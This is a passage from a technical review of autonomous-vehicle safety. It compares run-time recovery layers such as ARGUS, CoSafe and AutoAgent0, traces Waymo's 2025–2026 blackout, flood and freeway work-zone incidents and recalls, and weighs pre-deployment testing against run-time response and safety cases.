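Delay is the largest obstacle to using the layer on a road. The median request took 4.4 seconds with GPT-6 Astra, 4.7 with Opus 5 and 8.9 with Qwen3.5-9B, and the simulator paused while it waited for a recovery decision. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 65 metres in 4.7 seconds. On 12 routes used for timing, Opus 5 answered 60 recovery requests, an average of five per route, so the simulated clock left out roughly 20 seconds of waiting on each route. A car that has already stopped in a quiet street could wait that long for a decision, but a moving car would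 need a faster safety system to protect it during the wait.

### Coordinating several cars

CoSafe, the roadside system by Wang and colleagues, chooses paths for several cars together. To find a deadlock, it links each stationary car to any road user whose intended path overlaps its own, then checks whether these links form a closed loop. If car A is waiting for B, B for C, and C for A, all three need help.

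The roadside unit lists a few possible paths for each car it classifies as unsafe, then searches for the conflict-free combination with the lowest total penalty. Four cars with six possible paths each have 1,296 combinations. The search starts with every car braking, which is always available as a last resort, and drops a partial combination once its penalty reaches that of the best complete one found so far. Each car's own controller follows the path it receives. Cars classified as safe keep their own plans, and an unsafe car returns to its own plan after a set period without a new warning.

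Wang and colleagues compared CoSafe with ARGUS on TCP, UniAD and VAD. These are the total violations for the three models over the 46 test routes:

| Protection | Collisions | Ignored stop signals | Deadlocks | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 296 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| ARGUS in each car | 61 | 2 | 40 | 14 |
| CoSafe | 20 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

ARGUS prevented most of the collisions but nearly tripled the deadlocks because it handles each car separately. CoSafe's results depended heavily on coordination. In a test with TCP, Wang and colleagues let each unsafe car take its own best path from the same lists. Collisions rose to 82, compared with 21 without protection and two with the joint search.

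CoSafe reduced collisions on VAD from 133 to six but increased deadlocks from one to five. Wang and colleagues explain that some cars were already too close together for any forward path to work, so the unit stopped them all. CoSafe cannot command a car to reverse, which is how the blocked car in the AutoAgent0 example got free.

A CoSafe intervention took about 80 milliseconds to compute on average, but messages also have to reach the car. With TCP, the driving score fell from 92.4 to 90.0 when messages were delayed by 250 milliseconds and to 83.1 at 500 milliseconds, still above the 71.4 without protection. Losing 30% of the messages lowered the score only to 90.3. When a message is lost, the car follows its own plan, even if the unit has just flagged that plan as unsafe.

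### Rejecting commands that make the trip impossible

All these methods act on the car's path over the next few seconds. A command can be safe over that period and still make the trip impossible. Suppose an electric car has 40 kilometres of range left and is 25 kilometres from its destination. A faulty route planner sends it past the right exit, which adds 20 kilometres. Passing the exit is not dangerous, but the car can no longer arrive without charging.

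*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that checks commands for this kind of error before the car carries them out. The framework defines a trip by its required checkpoints, destination, areas to avoid and remaining fuel. The monitor predicts the effects of each command several steps ahead. If any predicted state is unsafe or rules out completing the trip, the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback controller slows the car and keeps it in its lane. The planner regains control when one of its commands passes the check.

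They ran each of six configurations 108 times in a simple highway simulator and inserted faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a forbidden area.

| Configuration | Trips completed | Trip-ending faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Checks the trip's current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Predicts driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
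| Collision-avoidance program (ORCA) | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
| Simplex for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Predicts driving safety and the trip | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

Simplex detected none of the faults because Tsai and Hariri set up the comparison without giving it information about checkpoints or fuel. The monitor that checked only the current state is a more informative comparison. It detected 41% of the faults but did not increase the number of completed trips compared with having no monitor, usually because it acted too late.

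Predicting further ahead raised the success rate from 52% with one step to 72% with four, but only to 73% with eight. A monitor can also reject good commands, and in runs without faults this false rejection rate was 8% with four steps, 11% with six and 2% with eight. This pattern may be due to chance, since the published averages are consistent with only six runs per setting.

The fallback activated in all 30 of the full system's failed trips but could not prevent the failure, and 24 of the failures involved unsafe driving. In nine, the monitor detected the fault late or not at all. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the system needs stronger recovery and the ability to plan a new route. A car that has missed an exit, for example, can rarely get back to it by slowing down in its lane.

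### What a wider choice costs

The table compares the designs on the four questions.

| Design | Trigger | What it changes | Who controls the car | How normal driving resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | A predicted collision | Speed | The braking function | When the way is clear, if it ever is |
| Simplex | The car is about to leave the recoverable region | The controller | The simple controller | When the car is safe and stable |
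| REDriver | A low margin of compliance | Part of the plan | The original system | Control never changes hands |
| AutoAgent0 | Every plan fails the test | The manoeuvre | The recovery layer | When a new plan passes |
| CoSafe | The roadside unit judges a car unsafe | The paths of one or more cars | Each car, on a path from the unit | After a period without warnings |
| Mission-level monitor | A command is unsafe or would ruin the trip | The command | The fallback controller | When a later command passes |

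Cars with a wider choice of responses can resolve more situations. Cars that can reverse or borrow another lane get past obstacles that would stop a car that can only brake, and cars that coordinate can break a deadlock. But finding a good response takes longer when there are more options. REDriver makes small repairs in a few milliseconds, while AutoAgent0 takes several seconds to choose a manoeuvre. These times come from different computers and simulators, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

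Verification also becomes harder. For a controller that only brakes, engineers can base a proof on stopping distance. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) extends this kind of proof to a Simplex design with two backup controllers, each with its own guarantee. Each backup needs a separate switching condition, with a safety margin so that it takes over early enough. AutoAgent0's 15 manoeuvres allow 3,375 sequences of three, before counting different speeds and distances. Nobody could prove them all safe in every scene, so the layer tests each path just before using it. The test is unreliable if the layer's information about the scene is wrong or incomplete.

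A car could combine these strengths by having a simple, fast controller slow or stop it while a slower system looks for a way out. *AutoAgent0* accepts that real cars would need an independent safety controller of this kind. This would work best where stopping is safe. In a place like the motorway ramp described earlier, even a five-second wait could be too long.

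## Remote help, operating limits and software repairs

When neither the main driving software nor its backup can resolve a problem on the road, the operator has to. Its staff can respond to a query from the car in seconds or minutes, take a whole fleet off the road in hours, narrow the operational design domain (ODD) the same day, and change the software over several weeks. Waymo did all of these between December 2025 and November 2026. Its recall filings give dates precise enough to check which hazards came back after a repair.

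### A question for a person

Remote assistance is meant for questions that a person could probably answer at a glance, such as the one about the school bus in Austin. The software uses the answer and continues driving.

Remote help takes time, so it suits a car that can wait. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels 290 metres in the ten seconds a remote worker might need to study the scene and reply, which could take it well into a closed lane. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) also notes that remote staff cannot always cope with sudden changes on fast roads.

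A car that cannot safely keep moving while it waits for remote help has to reach a minimal risk condition. Stopping relieves the time pressure on the remote worker, but the car then obstructs other road users until someone gets it moving or collects it, and a city can handle only a few such cars at a time.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a power substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went out across about a third of the city. Some Waymo cars switched on their hazard lights and stopped short of the dark junctions, while others stopped in the middle of them and forced drivers to swerve around them.

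Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may first ask a person to confirm this choice. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the outage, which also caused a surge of confirmation requests, and the staff fell behind. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

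Fast Company, an American magazine, reviewed hundreds of pages of city records, and GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of its investigation, gives the main figures. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to remove about 60 cars from the roads by hand. Six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf, and seven closed a road at Alamo Square. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and a fire crew on its way to the burning substation lost several minutes freeing another car. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line.

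These figures are second-hand, but they don't contradict Waymo's. They amount to about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, though some stops may have had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. A count of successful crossings leaves out how long each took and who was waiting behind the car.

Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it had suspended the service, and its cars were back on the roads by Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025). In its post, Waymo linked the decision to the city's advice that residents stay off the streets. GSMinfo reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie struggled to reach the company and finally wrote to its co-chief executive demanding that the service stop. Both accounts may be true. If GSMinfo's is, the city had no reliable way to tell Waymo that its cars were in the way during an emergency.

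To clear the streets, Waymo told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

### How a backlog grows

A modest shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose that remote workers can answer 100 requests a minute and that a blackout raises demand to 150. The backlog grows by 50 a minute, so after 20 minutes 1,000 requests are waiting. A car that sends a new request at that point waits

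1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 minutes

The delay also continues after the surge ends. If demand then falls to 80 requests a minute, the workers can handle only 20 extra requests a minute, so they need another 50 minutes to clear the backlog.

Stopped cars can make this worse by getting in the way of others, which then send questions of their own. Suppose that every 100 waiting requests generate five more each minute. With *Q* requests waiting, the backlog now grows at 50 + 0.05*Q* a minute, and after *t* minutes it reaches

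*Q* = 1,000 × (e^(0.05*t*) − 1)

After 20 minutes, that is about 1,720 requests and a 17-minute wait. The staff and the original demand are unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from cars blocking one another.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that robotaxis in the blackout were blocking one another, so freeing one could require first moving a particular car ahead of it. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may quickly answer "yes" to the fourth car in a line while the first is still waiting. Remote assistance that treats each car separately therefore has the same weakness as ARGUS, which prevented crashes in single cars but left groups of cars deadlocked.

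An operator can shorten the queue by adding staff or, as Waymo chose to do, by reducing the number of requests from its cars. Waymo wrote that it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that it was now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively".

The company doesn't describe how the cars use this information, but it probably helps them decide when to ask a person about a signal that looks dead. When a camera sees no lit lamp, the signal may be dead, or the camera may have missed a working one. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 1,000 is dead and the camera misses one working signal in 500. Only about a third of the signals that look dead really are, so asking a person makes sense. In a district where half the signals are dead, the share rises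 to 99.8%, and most of the questions waste the staff's time. Some risk remains, because out of 7,000 signals that looked dead, about 14 would be working, and some of those would be red. A car that treats them as four-way stops would at least stop before entering the junction.

This repair deals with one cause of overload. Information about power cuts would not help with a flooded street or a crowd. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and more training for firefighters and police, and said it had already trained over 25,000 first responders.

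Waymo had trouble in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, when traffic was disrupted during the city's fireworks, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Fireworks displays are scheduled, unlike substation fires, so the operator or the city can plan ahead to keep cars away. According to GSMinfo, the mayor's office now considers robotaxis good in ordinary conditions but unreliable in unusual ones, and uses electronic boundaries to keep them out of large events.

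### Floods

Keeping cars away from a hazard changes the ODD, and it can work well when someone knows where and when the hazard will occur. Waymo did this early on with rain. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported that the company paused its service there on 25 December 2025, five days after the blackout, because of a severe flash-flood warning.

The more serious problem appeared in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the filing NHTSA published, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. This car resembles Car E in the earlier example, except that it had detected the water.

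Waymo restricted its operations the same day, changing its weather rules and maps to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. On 24 April, its Safety Board, the internal body that decides on recalls, chose to recall 3,791 vehicles. In its filing dated 6 May, Waymo described the restrictions as an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one. In its reply to the company, NHTSA (2026) marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report.

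The distinction between the two remedies is easier to see in a simple formula:

expected violations = number of encounters × chance of mishandling each one

Suppose a fleet would encounter 200 flooded roads a year and drive into 5% of them, committing ten violations. Restrictions that keep the cars away from 80% of the floods would reduce the violations to two. But a car that reaches a flooded road would still have a 5% chance of driving into it, and only a repair to the driving software would change that rate.

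On 20 May, one month after the San Antonio incident, an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road in Atlanta and stayed there for about an hour until the company recovered it, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo said the rain had flooded the roads before the National Weather Service issued any flash-flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo uses those alerts, among other signals, to prepare its fleet for bad weather, so the restriction depended partly on them.

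Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta and four Texas cities. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that the company also promised software safeguards, including tighter rules for heavy rain and limits on access to areas prone to flash floods. At least some of these safeguards appear to be further restrictions on where and when the cars drive.

Downtown San Francisco received 2.31 inches of rain on 18 November, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had been monitoring the storm for hours and had already reduced the number of cars on the road. It stopped the service shortly after 11 a.m., but by then cars were stuck in the water. Mayor Lurie counted at least five. One stood in the lane with the shallowest water, which other drivers needed. Another was at a flooded junction with a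 passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, aboard, and staff tried for half an hour before they moved it remotely to the right-hand lane.

The service returned the next day, and Waymo stopped it again at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, this time before the next storms. "Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms" (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) quotes the company's reason: "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads." Waymo had discussed the forecast with the city for several days.

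Waymo seems to have learned from these events. Between 18 and 23 November, it went from reducing its fleet during a storm to withdrawing it beforehand, and it was in contact with the mayor's office before the trouble began. The November failure also differed from the one in April because the San Francisco cars stopped instead of driving on. Stalling in shallow water is much better for passengers than being carried away by deep water, but a stalled car can still block the road for an ambulance behind it.

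It is much less clear whether the cars themselves now handle water better. During a suspension the cars stay in the depot and don't encounter floods, so a storm that passes without incident doesn't test the software.

### Freeway work zones

The work-zone history has more rounds, and this time Waymo did deploy a software repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's chronology of the first two.

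On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. The Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its handling of planned closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo gave two possible reasons: the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or it had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, the software presumably treated the empty lane behind the cones as the safest place. Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo car that drove through a San Francisco construction zone that month, told CBS News that the car sped up with police in the distance and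 that he thought he was going to die.

The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The first version of the report published by NHTSA, dated 17 June, describes the planned software improvements in general terms. According to the amended version of 2 July, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better, ranks them higher among competing hazards, slows the car when it may be inside one, and responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a zone.

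The repair therefore covered prevention and recovery. It aimed to keep cars out of closed lanes, and to make them slower and easier to help if they got in anyway. Waymo started installing it on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and had it on every driverless car by 29 June. (Press reports date the return to July.)

The incursions resumed in the autumn, and Infobae counts 11 cars that entered closed freeway lanes from 1 October onward. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo narrowed its ODD on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures, and three more cars drove through coned-off areas on 9 November.

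Also on 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco met a traffic break, in which police vehicles drive slowly in front of traffic to hold it back. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes video of the car trying to get past the police vehicles and an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, for both testing and paid trips. The agency found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). CBS News reports that the DMV also stressed that the November incidents happened despite an earlier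 restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective measures. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had also stopped freeway trips in its other markets. Avoiding freeways can change the route, length and price of a trip (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). The company kept operating on ordinary streets and said it would continue freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel.

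Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other concerned officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, then was in a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software update for this second recall on 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. California's restriction was still in force on 23 November, according to the Los Angeles Times.

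### How much each repair taught the fleet

The table sets the two repair cycles side by side, counting days from the incident in the first row.

| Step | Flooded roads | Freeway work zones |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 20 April | 18 May, after six incursions in April |
| New operating limits | Same day | Next day |
| Decision to recall | 4 days | 21 days |
| Recall report | 16 days | 30 days |
| New software on every car | Still in development at the time of the report | 42 days |
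| Known recurrence | 30 days, in Atlanta | In the autumn, including three cars on 5 November |

Waymo imposed operating limits quickly in both cases, but its cars still met the hazard. In Atlanta, the official warnings lagged behind the rain, and on 9 November cars reached closures that the narrower ODD should have helped them avoid. Such a limit needs up-to-date information about the hazard's location. Contractors move cones during the night, so a lane that was open when the operator last updated its map can be full of workers an hour later.

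The software repairs are harder to judge. Waymo attributed the April incursions to missed ramp signs, and the May ones to missed construction zones or misplaced priorities. It described the autumn cases as "unusual circumstances". As with the school-bus violations, failures that looked the same seem to have had several causes, so fixing one left the others. This pattern is consistent with real learning about each cause, but the danger to road workers is the same whichever software fault is responsible.

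The counts don't clearly show an improvement. Waymo's filing lists 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and Infobae counts 11 from 1 October, the last three apparently on 9 November, the fortieth day. The fleet was about 16% larger by November, and restrictions had kept cars off some freeways during the spring period, so the rate per freeway mile could have risen or fallen. The autumn count also leaves out the first three months after the repair.

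Better evidence would have taken longer to collect. If incidents occur at random at a steady rate, a quiet period has to last about three times the average gap between them before it is good evidence (at the 95% level used earlier) that the rate has fallen. The 13 incursions in 38 days happened on only three dates, so the average gap between dates is nearly 13 days and the quiet period has to last 38. Counting each incursion separately would reduce that to nine days, but incursions clustered on so few dates don't fit the assumption that they occur at random. Waymo returned to the freeways nine days after it began installing the repair, with almost no driverless freeway driving in between. Its confidence must have come from simulation and supervised tests, which could include only the kinds of closure that its engineers had thought to try.

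At least 18 of the 24 known incursions happened on four days, with three to seven cars involved each day. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, so when the first car enters a closed lane, the operator could close that stretch of freeway to the rest of the fleet within minutes and study the cause later. On Route 101, this would not have protected the workers from the first car, but it might have kept out the second and third. That depends on how far apart the cars were and how soon the first one detected its mistake.

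Waymo's fleet does not learn automatically. Its repairs passed through two internal bodies and a federal filing, whereas EvoEye's search program retrains its monitor after every 20 simulated drives. Waymo's slower process is useful because new software can introduce faults, as it did when a release with an unintended effect led to the school-bus violations. However, the fleet has to rely on operating limits for weeks while engineers prepare and check a repair.

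### Waymo's reply and its crash record

Waymo's defence is that these were rare events in a fleet that is safer than human drivers. It called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that the closed-lane incursions caused no collisions or injuries. Potter reports Waymo's broader claim that, over all the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, they have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human-driven vehicles. The *Los Angeles Times* article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) supports part of this with its own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the company had put many more cars on the road.

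If the injury figure is right, Waymo's cars have 18 crashes with injuries where human drivers would have 100. Any decision to restrict the cars should take this large benefit into account, because some of the displaced passengers will travel with human drivers instead. However, the percentages come from Waymo, and they depend on choosing human drivers who travel on comparable roads.

Even an accurate average can hide a serious local problem. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a closed work zone, and that Waymo's cars are 100 times as likely as an average human driver to injure someone there. On all other roads they have 82% fewer injury crashes. The overall figure is

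(0.9999 × 0.18) + (0.0001 × 100) ≈ 0.19

The reduction shrinks from 82% to 81%. A work zone could be extremely dangerous and the company's headline number would barely change.

The lack of collisions in the closed lanes is also only limited evidence of safety. By the formula used earlier for clean test runs, 11 incursions without a collision are consistent with a collision risk of up to 24% per incursion. The bound would be higher if cars that entered the same closure on the same night were counted as one trial. Road crews bear this risk, although passengers get most of the benefit of a good average safety record. Infobae reports that unions and associations of road workers raised the danger after the incursions, because crews normally rely on eye contact with drivers.

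City records show some problems that crash counts omit. According to GSMinfo's summary, San Francisco bus drivers recorded over 100 problems with Waymo cars, and the city's emergency department recorded dozens of incidents a month. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that each such delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve. Police in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty car so that it contacts its support staff. Waymo provides about 500,000 paid trips a week across its cities, so most trips end without such problems, but when one goes wrong, public employees do some of the work of resolving it.

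### Other operators

Waymo dominates this record partly because it is by far the largest operator, with more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone. A company that drives more miles in more cities will meet more hazards and generate more filings. Infobae also mentions the 2023 restrictions on Cruise, a former competitor, and the Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. Neither report gives a dated sequence of incident, restriction, repair and recurrence like the two above, so they can't show whether those companies learned faster or slower than Waymo. A smaller fleet may have a clean record because its software is better or because it has not yet encountered hazards such as a blackout.

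## What testing and run-time response can each show

Software that passes all its tests, like a small fleet with a clean record, may not have encountered a hazard that would make it fail. Testing before deployment and responding at run time address this problem differently, and each can fail in its own way.

| | Testing before deployment | Run-time response |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before release, and again after each software change | During the drive, usually seconds before a violation |
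| Hazards covered | Those that somebody wrote into a scenario or that a search program reached | Any hazard, expected or not, that produces a sign the monitor can read |
| What it changes | Nothing until engineers repair the software, and then every car in the fleet | The speed, path or controller of one car, for a short time |
| Evidence it yields | Failure rates under stated conditions, which others can reproduce | Logs of alarms, takeovers and outcomes, with no record of what would have happened otherwise |
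| How it fails | The hazard is missing from the list, or the simulator misrepresents it | The monitor misses the danger, raises needless alarms, or hands over to a controller that has no good move |

In a simulator, engineers can run the same drive with and without a protective layer and count the violations each time. A car on a real street makes each drive only once, so an operator can't tell from a log of 1,000 takeovers how many collisions the takeovers prevented. The operator can estimate that number by recreating the scenes in simulation, but the estimate is subject to the simulator's errors.

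That is probably one reason why most published evidence for run-time resilience comes from simulation, including the results for ARGUS, CoSafe, REDriver, AutoAgent0 and the mission-level monitor. In the ARGUS and AutoAgent0 tests, the simulated clock stopped while the software computed. Robustness research also relies on simulation, but the Passat experiment at least checked its corruptions on a public street.

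Companies monitor real cars as they drive. Schubert and colleagues mention that the robotaxi company Zoox uses a "robot monitor" to assess the health of a vehicle's hardware and software, and that Waymo uses comparable methods. They know of no public account of how companies decide what to monitor. Outsiders can study the research prototypes in detail but have to judge the commercial systems mostly by their incidents.

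### One work zone, two defences

Suppose a contractor closes the right-hand lane of a city street overnight, using unusually shaped plastic barriers with 6-metre gaps between them instead of cones. An autonomous car's stored map still shows the lane as open.

A test finds the fault only if someone has written a scenario that triggers it. A suite of 50 work zones, all marked with cones, could miss it. In Fail2Drive, one driving model handled a simulated construction site perfectly until the researchers removed the cones. A search program would also miss the fault if its settings covered the number and position of the cones but not what might replace them. If someone does write the scenario, engineers can see the failure without putting anyone at risk and repair every car before the roadworks begin.

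A run-time layer can respond to a hazard even if no test included that scenario. ARGUS would take over if its detector picked up a barrier in the car's path, whatever the barrier was for.

Suppose it did. For a car 4.6 metres long, the safety margins around the barriers take up 4.6 of the 6 metres between them. That leaves 1.4 metres for the centre of the car, enough for the path search to find a way through. The search also penalises paths that stray from the original route, which runs down the closed lane. ARGUS could therefore steer around the first barrier and back through the gap behind it, towards the people working there. The response would then have made matters worse even though the monitor had worked correctly.

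The layer might also never activate. If the closed lane is empty along the car's projected path for the next three seconds, the monitor predicts no collision. Waymo says its cars' incursions into closed freeway lanes caused no collisions, so a monitor that predicted only collisions might not have activated the layer in any of them. To recognise the danger, the layer needs a rule about closed lanes, which an engineer has to think of in advance, just as a tester has to think of the scenario.

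### When a poor response cancels good detection

A simple formula combines recognising a danger with having a workable response:

violations left = original violations × (1 − share detected × share resolved) + violations caused by needless takeovers

Here "detected" means that the alarm came before the violation, and "resolved" means that the response then prevented it. The percentages are assumed, as are the 100 violations that a fleet would commit without any run-time layer and the 500 needless takeovers that each layer in the table makes.

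| Layer | Detected | Resolved | Chance that a needless takeover causes a violation | Calculation | Violations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detection, good response | 95% | 80% | 1% | 100 × (1 − 0.76) + 5 | 29 |
| Fair detection, good response | 60% | 80% | 1% | 100 × (1 − 0.48) + 5 | 57 |
| Good detection, weak response | 95% | 30% | 2% | 100 × (1 − 0.285) + 10 | 81.5 |
| Good detection, poor response | 95% | 10% | 2% | 100 × (1 − 0.095) + 10 | 100.5 |

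In the last row, the fleet is no safer than before, even though the monitor catches 95 of every 100 dangers. The backup controller drives during needless takeovers as well as necessary ones. Its quality affects safety in both cases, so a mediocre monitor with a good controller does better than an excellent monitor with a weak one.

The formula can be used for a rough interpretation of the results that Wang and colleagues published for ARGUS. Its takeovers preceded 94% of violations, and total violations on the short routes fell by 58%. If needless takeovers caused no violations, the response resolved about 62% of the detected dangers (0.58 ÷ 0.94). Perfect detection would have raised the reduction only from 58% to 62%, while resolving ten more of every 100 detected dangers would have raised it to about 67%. Improving the response therefore seems more promising than improving detection.

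On ordinary roads, needless takeovers make up more of the total than on a benchmark. The layer reduces violations only if

chance that a needless takeover causes a violation < (share detected × share resolved) ÷ needless takeovers per original violation

The best layer in the table has a numerator of 0.76 and makes five needless takeovers per original violation, so it can tolerate up to a 15% chance that a needless takeover leads to a violation. If it made 1,000 needless takeovers per original violation, that limit would fall to about one in 1,300. Under the 3 ÷ *n* bound for clean test runs, engineers would need nearly 4,000 needless takeovers without a violation to show that a layer met the lower limit.

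Testing and repair reduce the formula's other term, the 100 original violations. Suppose they remove half before release. If they remove a random half, the layer with 60% detection leaves 50 × (1 − 0.48) + 5 = 31 violations. But the testers may have found only dangers that the monitor would have caught anyway. The remaining 50 then include all 40 that the monitor misses, so it detects only 10 of them, and the layer leaves 50 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) + 5 = 47 violations.

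Bloomfield and colleagues advise engineers not to assume that failures are independent, and to estimate the correlation from experiments where they can. For a driverless car, this means testing the run-time layer on scenarios in which the driving software fails.

The formula counts a stall and a fatal collision as one violation each, which is a serious limitation. A proper comparison would weight violations by the harm they do.

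### Is resilience only the robustness of a larger system?

Whether a response counts as resilience seems to depend on what we include in the system. A monitor and a backup controller help the driving model recover from its mistakes if the system is the model alone. If the system is the whole car, they are ordinary parts of it, like a second brake circuit. The car then has some performance *P*(*d*) under each disturbance *d*, and what looked like resilience is just a higher robustness score. According to this objection, an engineer learns nothing about the car by distinguishing resilience from robustness.

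The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of driverless vehicles, links robustness to run-time responses. It defines a "control strategy" as a way to ensure "robust and safe operation", with examples including lower speeds, collision avoidance, stopping manoeuvres and remote intervention. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend setting resilience requirements for the whole transport service, including roadside sensors and cloud systems, and only then dividing them among the components.

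The objection is right for any fixed list of disturbances. If engineers put "mud on front camera" on the list and test the car with its backup layer switched on, the result is a robustness score. Recording the test over time would also show how soon the car detected the mud and how long it took to recover, but that is a more detailed measurement of the same test.

A robustness score applies to a stated set of disturbances, but a run-time layer can also adapt to disturbances outside that set. For example, a projection monitor reacts to an object in the car's path whether the planner missed it because of fog, a software fault or an unforeseen kind of barrier. Its designers specified the danger by its effect, which many unlisted causes can produce. Counting the monitor as part of the car doesn't add those causes to the set covered by the score.

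An objector could also define the set by its effects, such as "everything that puts a visible object in the car's path within three seconds". That is a stated set, but nobody can list its members or say how often each occurs, so nobody can compute an average or a worst case over it. Engineers can only sample it, and the sample will contain only causes that somebody thought of.

This reply is only partly right. A fixed layer can adapt only within the limits of its design. An empty closed lane produces none of the effects that ARGUS detects, so ARGUS is no better prepared for it than the driving model is. It is also hard to demonstrate adaptation to disturbances outside the stated set, because any disturbance used in a demonstration must first be specified. AutoAgent0 raised one model's success rate on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes from 63% to 83%. This is the right kind of evidence, but the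 routes become an ordinary test once developers begin tuning their software on them.

The reply is stronger when the system changes. An operator can close a stretch of freeway to its fleet an hour after the first incursion, and engineers can rewrite the software afterwards. If the objector counts the operator and engineers as part of the system, then that larger system is not fixed either, and a robustness score from last month may describe an earlier version of it.

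Robustness in one part of a system doesn't establish robustness in the whole. Computer scientists can sometimes prove that a neural network's output stays the same when one particular input changes slightly, a property called pointwise robustness. Bloomfield and colleagues judge that pointwise robustness is not evidence that the system is robust.

### The safety case and UL 4600

Developers have to combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough under stated assumptions. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires one. It sets no pass mark or minimum number of test miles. The developer supports its claims with arguments and evidence, then submits the case to independent assessment.

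Bloomfield and colleagues think a safety case should at least describe the system and its surroundings, establish how much trust the system needs, and establish whether it deserves that trust at launch. It should also address whether the system will stay trustworthy as its environment changes, new threats develop and parts fail. Testing can establish most of this, but evidence from the road is needed to show whether the system stays trustworthy after launch.

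UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which Schubert and colleagues describe as measurements that engineers attach to the claims in a safety case to check whether the assumptions still hold. Suppose a safety case claims that the cars recognise 99.9% of closed lanes, but the fleet meets 500 closures and cars drive into three of them. If the claim were true, the chance of cars driving into three or more would be only about 1.4%, so the operator has good reason to doubt it, even though every test passed and nobody was hurt.

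### What regulators require

The main regulators now ask for evidence from both before and after deployment.

| Rules | Status | Before deployment | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Safety case, independent assessment | Safety performance indicators |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Audit of safety management, assessment of the safety concept, scenario tests, checks on simulation | Event log in each vehicle, reports by the manufacturer |
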